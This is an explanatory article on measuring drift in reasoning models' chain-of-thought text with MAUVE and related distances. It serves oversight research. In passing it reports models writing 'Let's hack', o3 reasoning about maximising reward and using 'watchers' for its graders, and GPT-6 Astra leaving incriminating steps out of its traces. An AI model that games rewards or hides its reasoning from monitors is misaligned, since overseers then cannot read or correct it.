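# MAUVE and other embedding-based distances for detecting drift in model reasoning text

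## Reasoning text, reference text and the distance between them

MAUVE, the Fréchet distance and precision-recall measures score how far one collection of texts is from another. Each turns every text into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares the two sets of vectors. For text, researchers have mostly used them to check how closely machine-written prose resembles human prose. A newer use would be to monitor the text that AI models write while working out an answer, and detect whether training moves it away from human language. Most of the evidence that the measures work comes from news, stories and web pages, so the case for using them on reasoning text is partly an inference from other kinds of writing.

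### Reasoning traces and what training rewards

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) point out that a trace contains plans, doubts and apparent realisations as well as deductions. One of their examples is a school problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The trace opens "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" and then restates the numbers, much as a person thinking aloud might.

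Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not ask for this. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better-graded attempts more probable. The outcome-based kind grades the final answer and puts no direct reward on the reasoning before it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a nearly pure case, a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. One reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and another, with equal weight, on whether the reasoning stood between the right pair of tags. The content between the tags earned nothing. Training then compared each output's total reward $r_i$ with the rewards of its group:

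$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers are right and all 16 outputs use the tags properly, each correct output gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of the whole output, trace and answer, so odd wording that happens to precede a correct answer also becomes more likely.

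People who oversee models read traces because a model about to misbehave often writes down that it will. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in which the trace contained phrases like "Let's hack", and gives two reasons why traces should be informative. First, in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text, because results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only that way. Second, models learn from human writing to use words roughly as humans do. Only this learned habit makes the text readable, and a reward for correct answers does nothing in particular to preserve it. The worry that traces will become less informative has grown more pressing since September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reported that overseers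 could learn less from Astra's traces than from those of its predecessor.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) give an example of drifted text in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, where they trained a small Llama model on school mathematics with outcome-based rewards. In one question, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. The model writes "The total cost of the dog is $100", subtracts the discount, and finishes with "The cost of the grooming is $70". The answer is right, but the question never gives a price for the dog, and the model has used "the total cost of the dog" to mean the groomer's price before the discount. Sullivan and Koller also quote a much more severe case that the evaluation organisation METR found in OpenAI's GPT-5, which includes fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions."

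### Why compare collections

A reader can notice "Ear illusions" without statistics. The dog is harder, because a reader who saw only that trace would probably take it for a slip. Other traces from the same kind of training, about sheep, DVDs and jewels, repeatedly use sentences of the form "The number of … is …". Each sentence is grammatical and most are true, but the pattern seems to recur unusually often. Sullivan and Koller present these traces as anecdotes, and a handful of them can't establish a rate, but they illustrate a difference that only a comparison of whole collections could confirm. Ordinary prose can also differ in ways that no single text reveals. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in its machine-written texts and 870 times in its large human corpus, yet no editor would cut the phrase from any one text as inhuman.

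The standard approach treats a collection of texts as a sample from a probability distribution. A language model, together with the rule for picking words from its predictions, defines a distribution $Q$ that gives every possible text a probability. Human writing of the same kind is a sample from another distribution, $P$. Nobody can write $P$ down, but anyone can collect examples from it, and these examples form the reference corpus. The two collections differ when $P$ and $Q$ assign different probabilities to the same texts, which can happen even if every text in both collections is unremarkable.

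Long texts almost never repeat word for word, so comparing frequencies requires some way to judge which texts are alike. One way is to use embeddings, which are vectors that a fixed language model assigns to texts so that those it treats as similar get nearby vectors. *emb-diversity* (2026), a paper on a tool for measuring the variety within a collection, compared about 800 human essays with about 800 machine-written ones on the same topics by computing the average distance between pairs of essays within each set. With an embedding model built to capture meaning, the averages were 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine essays. With one built to capture style, they were 0.348 and 0.089. The machine essays were about as varied in meaning as the human ones but far more uniform in style. This difference could not be seen in any single essay, and it would not have shown up with the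 meaning embeddings alone.

### KL divergence and the two errors

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) borrows statistical names for two ways a model's distribution can go wrong. A model makes a Type I error when it writes text that humans would not, such as the same idea over and over, and a Type II error when it fails to write text that humans would. For example, many systems discard improbable words as they generate, which prevents them from producing some good human sentences.

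Both errors have a natural measure in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For every possible text $x$, the formula takes the logarithm of how much more probable $x$ is under $P$ than under $Q$ and weights it by how often $P$ produces $x$. The total measures how badly $Q$ predicts samples from $P$. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it.

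Suppose that every trace is either in full sentences or in clipped notes. Humans write sentences 90% of the time and notes 10% of the time, while a model splits evenly. With natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures the Type I error, and here it is the larger of the two because the model writes far too many notes. Now let the model give up notes altogether. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ drops to about 0.11, while $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, the Type II error, becomes infinite: one human trace in ten is of a kind to which the model gives no probability at all. (MAUVE gets around such infinities by comparing each distribution with a blend of both.)

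The direction of the KL divergence matters for measuring drift. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ averaged over prompts, with $P$ the human distribution, which penalises what the model has stopped writing. If a model produces gibberish in 1% of its traces and matches the human distribution in the rest, its drift by this definition is only about 0.01. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, however, is infinite if humans never write such gibberish, and large if they write it extremely rarely. If drift begins with a few strange fragments in otherwise normal text, a measure that tracks only omissions will be slow to detect it.

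### From two piles of text to a score

None of this can be computed directly on text, because the human probabilities are unknown and the sum runs over every possible sequence of words. All the measures covered here avoid this problem with the same four steps.

1. Collect two samples, one of human text and one of model text. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 model texts in each of their experiments.
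2. Embed every text with the same fixed language model. Theirs was GPT-2 Large.
3. Summarise each set of vectors. MAUVE sorts the vectors into clusters and counts how many fall in each, which gives a histogram. The Fréchet distance keeps only the average vector and the way the vectors spread around it. Precision and recall mark out the region that each set occupies.
4. Compare the two summaries, usually to get a single number. Precision and recall keep two, one for each kind of error.

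The third step varies most. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a longer treatment of the same measure, estimates the score in several ways, using clusters, a classifier or fitted Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, so even one measure can use different kinds of summary. Kernel distances such as maximum mean discrepancy do very little summarising and work from the similarities between pairs of vectors.

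Pillutla and colleagues tested their procedure on continuations of web text, news and stories, none longer than 1,024 tokens (word pieces), or about 750 words. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per question early in its training and 65,536 later. The procedure's four steps will produce a score for any text, with no indication of whether anyone has checked the score on that kind of text.

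### Unlike human text, hard to read, or unfaithful

The distances measure only how much a trace differs from human text. They don't measure whether it is hard to follow or whether it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, though these three properties are easy to confuse.

How closely a trace resembles reference text does not determine how legible it is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, which a reader who knows only English cannot follow. But bilingual people often switch languages, so Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing counts as drift in their sense. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, treat length, repetition and changes of direction as obstacles to a reader, and also test whether a weaker model can continue a half-finished trace. A rambling trace in flawless English does badly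 on the first three measures, while the trace about the dog is strange but easy to follow.

Even careful authors conflate distance from human language with legibility. Sullivan and Koller define drift as distance from human language, then measure it by asking three small models to guess a trace's final answer from part of the trace, with the question withheld. This tests legibility, so it measures drift only if text gets harder to follow as it gets less human. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes indicators for developers to publish, including one called "naturalness". The first version of the report measured naturalness by the share of reasoning tokens that count as human language. The November 2026 version kept the name but replaced this measure with a rating of legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

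Faithfulness, the match between the trace and the computation behind the answer, is even further from what embedding distances measure, and Davies and Bearman test it separately. It is somewhat connected to legibility. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training aimed only at faithfulness also raised legibility scores, by 1.5 points on average. But readable text can still mislead badly. Levy and colleagues showed 80 people sentences from traces and asked which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change what the model wrote next. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the trace about James, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not on the earlier sentence that stated the distance. The test is somewhat harsh, because a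 fact can be deleted from the trace without effect if it is also in the question, as the sprint length was.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model from successive points in its trace, 50 times at each point, without deleting anything, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching that answer, which was correct, did not change. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. Both sentences are fluent, human-sounding self-checks, so a measure of similarity to human text is unlikely to distinguish them.

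The decline OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is largely of this kind. Astra has more control over its traces than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in them. A trace that leaves out the incriminating step but is otherwise ordinary English could fall in the middle of the distribution of human text.

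## How reasoning text changes under outcome-based reinforcement learning

Some of the best-documented changes in reasoning traces involve ordinary words. *Logic-RL* (2025) tracked word frequencies over the first 1,800 training steps of a model learning to solve logic puzzles. "Check" and "verify" slowly became more common, with no sudden jump. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) showed the same trend in a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. It counted checking words separately before and after the sentence where the right answer first appeared. Both counts rose, so part of the change was the model re-checking answers it already had.

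Training can also narrow a model's habits. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model first trained on worked puzzle solutions proposed hypotheses and backtracked less and less during reinforcement learning on puzzles. On hard mathematics problems, its longest unbroken run of computing and checking grew from an average of 3.2 steps to 6.6. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a more extreme case. A model that started without any example reasoning became incoherent partway through training and then stopped writing reasoning at all, while still receiving the reward for correct format. Models first trained on written-out reasoning stayed coherent.

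These changes alter the typical trace, so a distance between collections of traces should detect them. But most of them leave every sentence readable, and a trace with more "let me check" in it is arguably no less human, although other changes are stranger.

### Kinds of strange text

Clipped writing leaves out articles, small verbs and filler words. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) quotes an example from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3: "we must decide what to answer to board to maximize final reward". DeepSeek V3.2, a successor to the R1 models, starts a trace in fairly complete sentences but gets more clipped as it goes on, using "is" and "are" less often and leaving out the space after a comma more often.

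The finished o3 scattered "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" through its reasoning where they didn't belong, and sometimes wrote the same word twice in a row. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. A small Gemma model that Sullivan and Koller trained on school mathematics showed a milder form of repetition, beginning one solution with "Chicken sausages are 38. Chicken sausages are 38."

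The classic case of language switching is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in early 2025, but newer models do it too. The February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. The foreign words often made sense within their English sentences, and they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

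Words can also change meaning during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used these words more often, and more often to mean whoever or whatever might be grading it rather than anything in the task. It also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment generally, and in five test scenarios it used the word more than "OpenAI". Such terms are harder to spot than "disclaim", and finding them took extensive manual review. Sullivan and Koller saw something similar with notation in the small models they trained, one of which wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25.

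The most severe change is a short unreadable stretch in an otherwise readable reasoning trace. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning but then wrote a coherent final answer.

Few of these examples include measurements at successive checkpoints. The o3 study does, but the GPT-5.3-Codex figures compare different models, which may differ in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

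### What outcome rewards permit

Sullivan and Koller give a formal account of why traces might drift. They apply their definition of drift to pairs consisting of a trace $z$ and an answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $P$ is the human distribution and $\pi$ is the model. They represent outcome-based training as any sequence of checkpoints in which the average reward never falls, and compare it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. Their three theorems, in plain words, are:

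1. Outcome-based training can end arbitrarily far from human language, whatever the task and the starting model.
2. Supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit on drift, because the model must go on predicting a fixed set of texts at least as well as it did at the start.
3. For any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward.

Sullivan and Koller prove Theorem 1 by considering a model that writes one particular trace more and more often, followed by the right answer. They pick the trace that humans are least likely to write, but the proof would work with any trace. The model's probability for every other trace approaches zero, and that alone makes the divergence infinite. A model that recited one flawless human solution to each question would therefore count as having drifted infinitely far. This happens because KL divergence, in the direction they use, mainly penalises a model for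 omitting traces that humans write. Theorem 1 is correct, but it applies as much to a loss of variety as to gibberish, and a loss of variety needn't make any trace harder to oversee.

The limit in Theorem 2 may be far too high to matter in practice. It depends on the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data, and that ratio could be extremely large. Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised run can drift further than an outcome-based run on the same task. They contrast only what each kind of training rules out.

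Theorem 3 has the most worrying implication, since it is taken to suggest that developers cannot keep traces easy to monitor without losing performance on the hardest tasks. But its proof doesn't depend on the trace. The highest reward goes to a model that always gives the most likely correct answer. Humans give every answer with some small probability, so a model that never errs is infinitely far from them under the theorem's definition of distance.

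A small example shows how this works. Suppose that humans reach the right answer 60% of the time whatever trace they write, and that a model writes traces exactly as humans do but answers correctly with probability $a$. With one possible wrong answer, its drift is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{a} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{1-a}$$

This is 0.31 when the model is right 90% of the time, 1.18 at 99% and 2.09 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1, even though the traces haven't changed.

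Sullivan and Koller grant that the drift can occur entirely in the answers. But they argue that if a model writes the usual human traces for a problem most people get wrong, and then gives the right answer, the words in those traces must have changed meaning. That is possible, but the model might also have reached the answer without relying on the trace. Their argument also covers only problems that most people get wrong. On problems that people can solve but sometimes get wrong, a model can earn more reward by writing more of the good human solutions and fewer of the bad ones, while every trace remains recognisably human.

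They also don't say how much drift is needed to reach a useful level of accuracy, and they ran no experiment to test Theorem 3. DeepSeek provides better evidence for a trade-off. When it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, the model's traces became more readable but its performance fell. DeepSeek measured this for only one kind of change in one model.

### Testing the idea on school mathematics

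The theorems describe what training can do, and Sullivan and Koller separately hypothesize about when drift happens. They expect little drift when reinforcement learning just makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, which is often the case. When the task forces the model to discover new behaviour, nothing constrains the wording of the trace, and the model can pick up odd language along with the new skill.

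The study used three small models that had not been trained as assistants: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Each learned to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by outcome-based reinforcement learning and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning. Each combination was run with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total. The study estimated drift with its own legibility test, in which other small models guess the answer from part of a trace.

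Before training, all three models tended to answer the question and then continue into new questions they made up. Training graded only the last answer, so a model could earn more reward just by learning to stop. That accounts for about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement. Counting both first and last answers, Qwen already solved about 61% of the problems before training, while Llama solved 8% and Gemma 3%, so Llama and Gemma had to learn something new.

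| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, difference | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The numbers are differences in the area under a curve over successively longer parts of the trace. A negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than the supervised ones. Llama and Gemma drifted by this measure and Qwen did not, as the hypothesis predicts. In the last row, the readers were other runs of the same model with the same kind of training. The Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following each other's traces than the supervised runs were. Sullivan and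 Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction.

The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in family and initial skill as well as in how much it had to learn. The comparison also includes no measurements from before training. The supervised models had just learned to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, so they may have moved closer to standard school mathematics while the other models stayed roughly where they were.

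Another weakness of the guessing test is that it favours traces that do their arithmetic early. For a problem about buying shoes, a supervised model began with "He bought 2 * 3 = 6 pairs", while the one trained by reinforcement learning first repeated from the question that each of John's three children gets two pairs. A reader who sees only the second opening has no calculation to go on, even if the English is human-like. Sullivan and Koller note that they used only one dataset and that none of their traces became as unreadable as the worst from large commercial models.

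### Unreadable stretches in larger models

Jose studied 14 larger models. Among models trained in the same way, the larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning, and legibility fell as questions got harder. When Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the models answer from what was left, accuracy dropped by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable text helped the models answer correctly. But cutting a trace short can also remove readable reasoning that comes later, so the drop probably overstates how much the unreadable text helped. A fairer comparison would cut the same amount of readable text from traces of the same length.

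*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests legibility by measuring how well much weaker models can finish a problem from part of a trace. It covers about 84,000 traces from 12 open models. R1 came third on this measure and QwQ fourth, although Jose names both among the models that often wrote illegible text. Jose used an AI judge to look for meaningless passages, and a trace can contain such passages and still be useful to a weak reader. The studies also used different questions. The weak readers saw only problems that all the large models had solved, which were probably easier, and Jose found less illegible text on easier questions.

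More accurate models tended to produce traces that were less useful to weak readers, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so more capable models' traces are not necessarily harder to use.

Jose found one clear exception in Anthropic's Claude models, whose reasoning traces were notably more legible. This might mean that outcome-based training can leave traces readable, or that something else kept Claude's readable. Anthropic (2025) stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. A new model can still pick up a readable style if it starts out by imitating its predecessor's traces.

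The comparison is even harder to interpret for newer models. Redwood Research reports in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the AI graders in some recent OpenAI training runs could see the traces, and that Anthropic made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader that sees a trace may favour a readable one even if nobody asked it to, so those runs were not purely outcome-based.

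Claude's lead in legibility may also be shrinking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser, more jargon-heavy and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* quotes Anthropic reporting some increase in illegible thinking in Sonnet 5. Most of that text was at least partly understandable, but some was so compressed that it was hard to follow.

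### Compression, aimless drift or a reader's failure

Researchers disagree about what odd reasoning text is. Some see it as compression. Long traces cost money, so developers often penalise length, which pushes models to say more in fewer tokens. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with such a penalty, and its clipped later passages look like the result.

Abbreviating words in reasoning text doesn't always save tokens. In one puzzle about events named after animals, V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. A 92-token passage in this shorthand takes only 89 tokens with the words written out. The model seems to be imitating the way people take notes. Its occasional Chinese also suggests imitation. One trace contains a wrong character that sounds exactly like the right one, which is an easy mistake for a person typing Chinese phonetically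 but an odd one for a model inventing an efficient code. If so, clipped traces might be far from textbook prose but quite close to people's rough notes.

A small informal experiment in December 2025 tested the compression view with token entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of all tokens in a collection that are token $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is high when a text spreads its use over many different tokens and low when it relies on a few. If training packed more information into each token, entropy should rise. The experiment compared the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B with an ordinary instruction-following version that was told to think first, on the same prompts. The reasoning version's traces had about 0.7 bits less entropy, roughly the same drop as if a writer who used all their words equally often cut their vocabulary by almost 40%. Traces from the larger Qwen3-8B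 also had lower entropy than ordinary answers and text from the base model.

This is weak evidence against the simplest form of the compression view. Token entropy measures variety of vocabulary and ignores word order, so it doesn't measure how much each token contributes to solving the problem. A model might first drop the varied adjectives and other decoration found in ordinary answers, which would lower entropy, and later start compressing the substance, which would raise it again. Testing that would take many checkpoints from a single run, and the experiment had none.

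Another view is that odd text comes from aimless drift. The reward doesn't depend on wording, so wording drifts as speech does in isolated communities. Writing "disclaim" twice in a row doesn't shorten the text. Sullivan and Koller's results fit this view fairly well, because text from one run became harder for models from other runs to read, and the shoe example is longer than the supervised solution.

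Sceptics reply that a model starts with strong habits from human text, and that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to where the model began. They attribute o3's strange traces to a flawed training setup, since the traces of most other companies' models are much closer to ordinary English. Some have read hundreds of traces from open models without finding the kind of gibberish that Jose reports. Defenders of the drift view answer that nobody outside those companies knows what pressure they apply to keep the traces readable. Both arguments have some merit, which makes it hard to learn much from comparing finished models.

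The remaining possibility is that the text makes sense and the reader is missing something. Sullivan and Koller give a mild example in the style of recent Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which someone who knows the jargon can read as "only owners can merge". Jose's truncation result allows for a stronger version, in which even apparent nonsense is useful to the model. But Jose also considers other explanations, including tokens left over from training that no longer do anything and steganography, which is hiding one message inside another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

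Different kinds of strange text may have different causes. V3.2's shorthand looks borrowed from human notes, while "watchers" looks like a word whose meaning shifted with use. The repeated words in o3 may not come from outcome-based training. A researcher who studied its checkpoints attributes them mostly to later safety training, which acted directly on the traces, and says the shifts in meaning were present before that safety training. A comparison between the base model and the finished o3 would have combined the two effects.

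## How MAUVE is computed

MAUVE scores how closely a histogram of the number of human texts in each cluster matches the same histogram for model texts. Pillutla et al. (2021) used the settings below.

### From texts to two histograms

GPT-2 Large first turns each of 10,000 texts, 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written, into a vector. Principal component analysis then shortens the vectors by finding the directions along which the pooled vectors vary most and keeping just enough of them to account for 90% of the total variance. A feature that appears in only a handful of texts adds little to that variance, so this step may discard it. Finally, before clustering, each vector is rescaled to length one so that only its direction matters.

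The clustering method is k-means, with k = 500. It places 500 centres among the vectors, then repeatedly assigns each vector to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. The outcome depends on where the centres start, so Pillutla and colleagues ran it five times and kept the best fit.

MAUVE clusters the human and model vectors together so that corresponding bars in the two histograms represent the same cluster. Each comparison therefore creates its own clusters, and scoring ten checkpoints against one reference corpus uses ten different sets of clusters, unless they are fixed in advance.

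Counting the texts in each cluster gives two histograms, $P$ and $Q$, with 500 bars each. $P(j)$ is the share of human texts that fall in cluster $j$, and $Q(j)$ is the same share for model texts. From here on, $P$ and $Q$ mean these histograms and not the full distributions over texts.

People can interpret some of the clusters. Pillutla and colleagues examined those from a comparison of news articles by checking which website each article came from, information that MAUVE doesn't use. Of the 21 clusters with at least 20 articles, seven contained articles from only one or two websites. Another contained articles from Canadian newspapers and one from Baltimore, and another contained articles from three investment sites.

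*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* adds 0.5 to each cluster's text count. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, an empty cluster then has a share of about 0.0001 instead of zero. In the paper's tests, this did not change the ranking of models, but it changed the scores, in one case from 0.878 to 0.906 and in another from 0.016 to 0.033. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The scores below come from the original version unless stated otherwise.

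### From histograms to a curve

KL divergence doesn't work for comparing the histograms directly because it is infinite whenever a cluster contains texts from only one side. Such clusters are common in practice. Even for the best GPT-2 text, about 2% of the histogram bars were empty, and for the worst, around 30% were.

MAUVE therefore compares each histogram with the mixture

$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

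Any cluster that contains human text now has a share of at least $\lambda P(j)$ in the mixture, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ can never exceed $\ln(1/\lambda)$. The same reasoning caps $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)$ at $\ln(1/(1-\lambda))$. For the earlier model that gave up clipped notes, an even mixture contains 5% notes, and the infinite divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_{1/2}) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.95} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.05} \approx 0.02$$

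An even mixture is an arbitrary choice, so MAUVE uses a grid of values of $\lambda$. Each value gives a softened Type I error, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)$, and a softened Type II error, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the mixture becomes nearly all human text, so the first error approaches $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ and the second approaches zero. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the first error approaches zero and the second approaches $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$.

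Each pair of errors then becomes a point on a graph:

$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big), \qquad c = 5$$

The exponential turns an error of zero into 1 and an infinite error into 0, so the points always lie in the unit square. MAUVE is the area under the curve they trace, with (0, 1) and (1, 0) added as endpoints. If the histograms are identical, every point is at (1, 1) and the area is 1.

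### An example with two clusters

Suppose there are only two clusters. Human texts divide evenly between them, so $P = (0.5, 0.5)$. The first cluster contains 80% of the model's texts, so $Q = (0.8, 0.2)$.

| λ | Mixture R | KL(Q‖R) | KL(P‖R) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.193 | 0 | (0.38, 1) |
| 0.75 | (0.575, 0.425) | 0.113 | 0.011 | (0.57, 0.94) |
| 0.5 | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.054 | 0.047 | (0.76, 0.79) |
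| 0.25 | (0.725, 0.275) | 0.015 | 0.113 | (0.93, 0.57) |
| near 0 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.223 | (1, 0.33) |

In the middle row, for instance, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$ is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.35) \approx 0.054$, and $e^{-5 \times 0.054} \approx 0.76$. With a fine grid of $\lambda$ values, the area under the curve is about 0.88.

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ reflects the curve in the diagonal but doesn't change the area under it. The score is therefore symmetric, so you can't tell from it whether a model writes too much of something or too little. You can tell from the ends of the curve, because they depend on the two ordinary KL divergences. Anyone using MAUVE to look for strange new text should probably keep the whole curve, not just the area.

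The value 0.88 also depends heavily on $c$. With the same two histograms, $c = 1$ gives 0.99 and $c = 10$ gives 0.68. Pillutla and colleagues chose 5 because it gave readable values for both good and terrible text. Changing $c$ doesn't change which of two models scores higher if one model's curve lies entirely above the other's. If the curves cross, the ranking may change, because $c$ affects how much each part of the curve contributes to the area. Pillutla and colleagues state more generally that $c$ never changes the ranking, since the exponential preserves order, and the ranking didn't change in their experiments.

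With $c = 5$, the score also has a minimum of exactly 1/252, or about 0.004, which it reaches when the two collections share no clusters. Once a model's text falls outside every human cluster, drifting further from human text doesn't change the score.

Scores near 1 matter more for detecting drift, and in that range MAUVE barely responds to small shifts. Halving the shift in the example, so that the model's texts split 65 to 35 instead of 80 to 20, raises the score from 0.88 to 0.99 and shrinks its distance from 1 by a factor of about 14. The model from earlier that writes gibberish in 1% of its traces and otherwise matches human text perfectly scores 0.999, even if all the gibberish lands in its own cluster. At 10% gibberish, it still scores 0.92.

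A flat scale doesn't by itself hide a change, because it also compresses the random noise in the score. But a plot of MAUVE over training could look reassuringly level for quite a while after the reasoning traces had begun to change.

### The evidence from GPT-2

The 2021 paper validated MAUVE on models that are all long obsolete. Most of the tests used GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019 in four sizes, to continue web articles from their first 35 tokens. Researchers already roughly agreed on which of this text was good and which was bad, so Pillutla and colleagues could check whether MAUVE ranked it correctly.

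The largest differences came from the decoding method, the rule for picking each word from the model's predictions. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, which made models of that time repeat themselves endlessly. One sample about sorting fabric keeps repeating "I like to use a small, sharp knife." Plain sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities and occasionally picks a bad one. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable words that together cover, say, 95% of the probability. For GPT-2 XL, the largest size, MAUVE was 0.02 for greedy decoding, 0.88 for plain sampling and 0.94 for nucleus sampling, the expected order.

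Perplexity, a common alternative, measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Researchers usually preferred text with perplexity close to that of human writing, but by this standard the repetitive greedy text wrongly ranked above plain sampling. Pillutla and colleagues also built nonsense text by choosing the first 15% of the tokens at random and the rest to bring the perplexity to the human level. Its perplexity matched that of human writing almost exactly, but its MAUVE score was 0.06.

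That result is mildly encouraging for detecting gibberish in reasoning traces, but every text in this test was nonsense from its first words. Detecting one bad passage in an otherwise readable trace is much harder.

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE mainly by how well it agreed with human readers. They used the four sizes of GPT-2, each with plain and nucleus sampling, and added the human originals as a ninth setting. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 214 raters compared two continuations of the same opening and chose which was more likely to be by a human, which was more interesting and which made more sense. Each of the 36 pairs of settings got 90 ratings.

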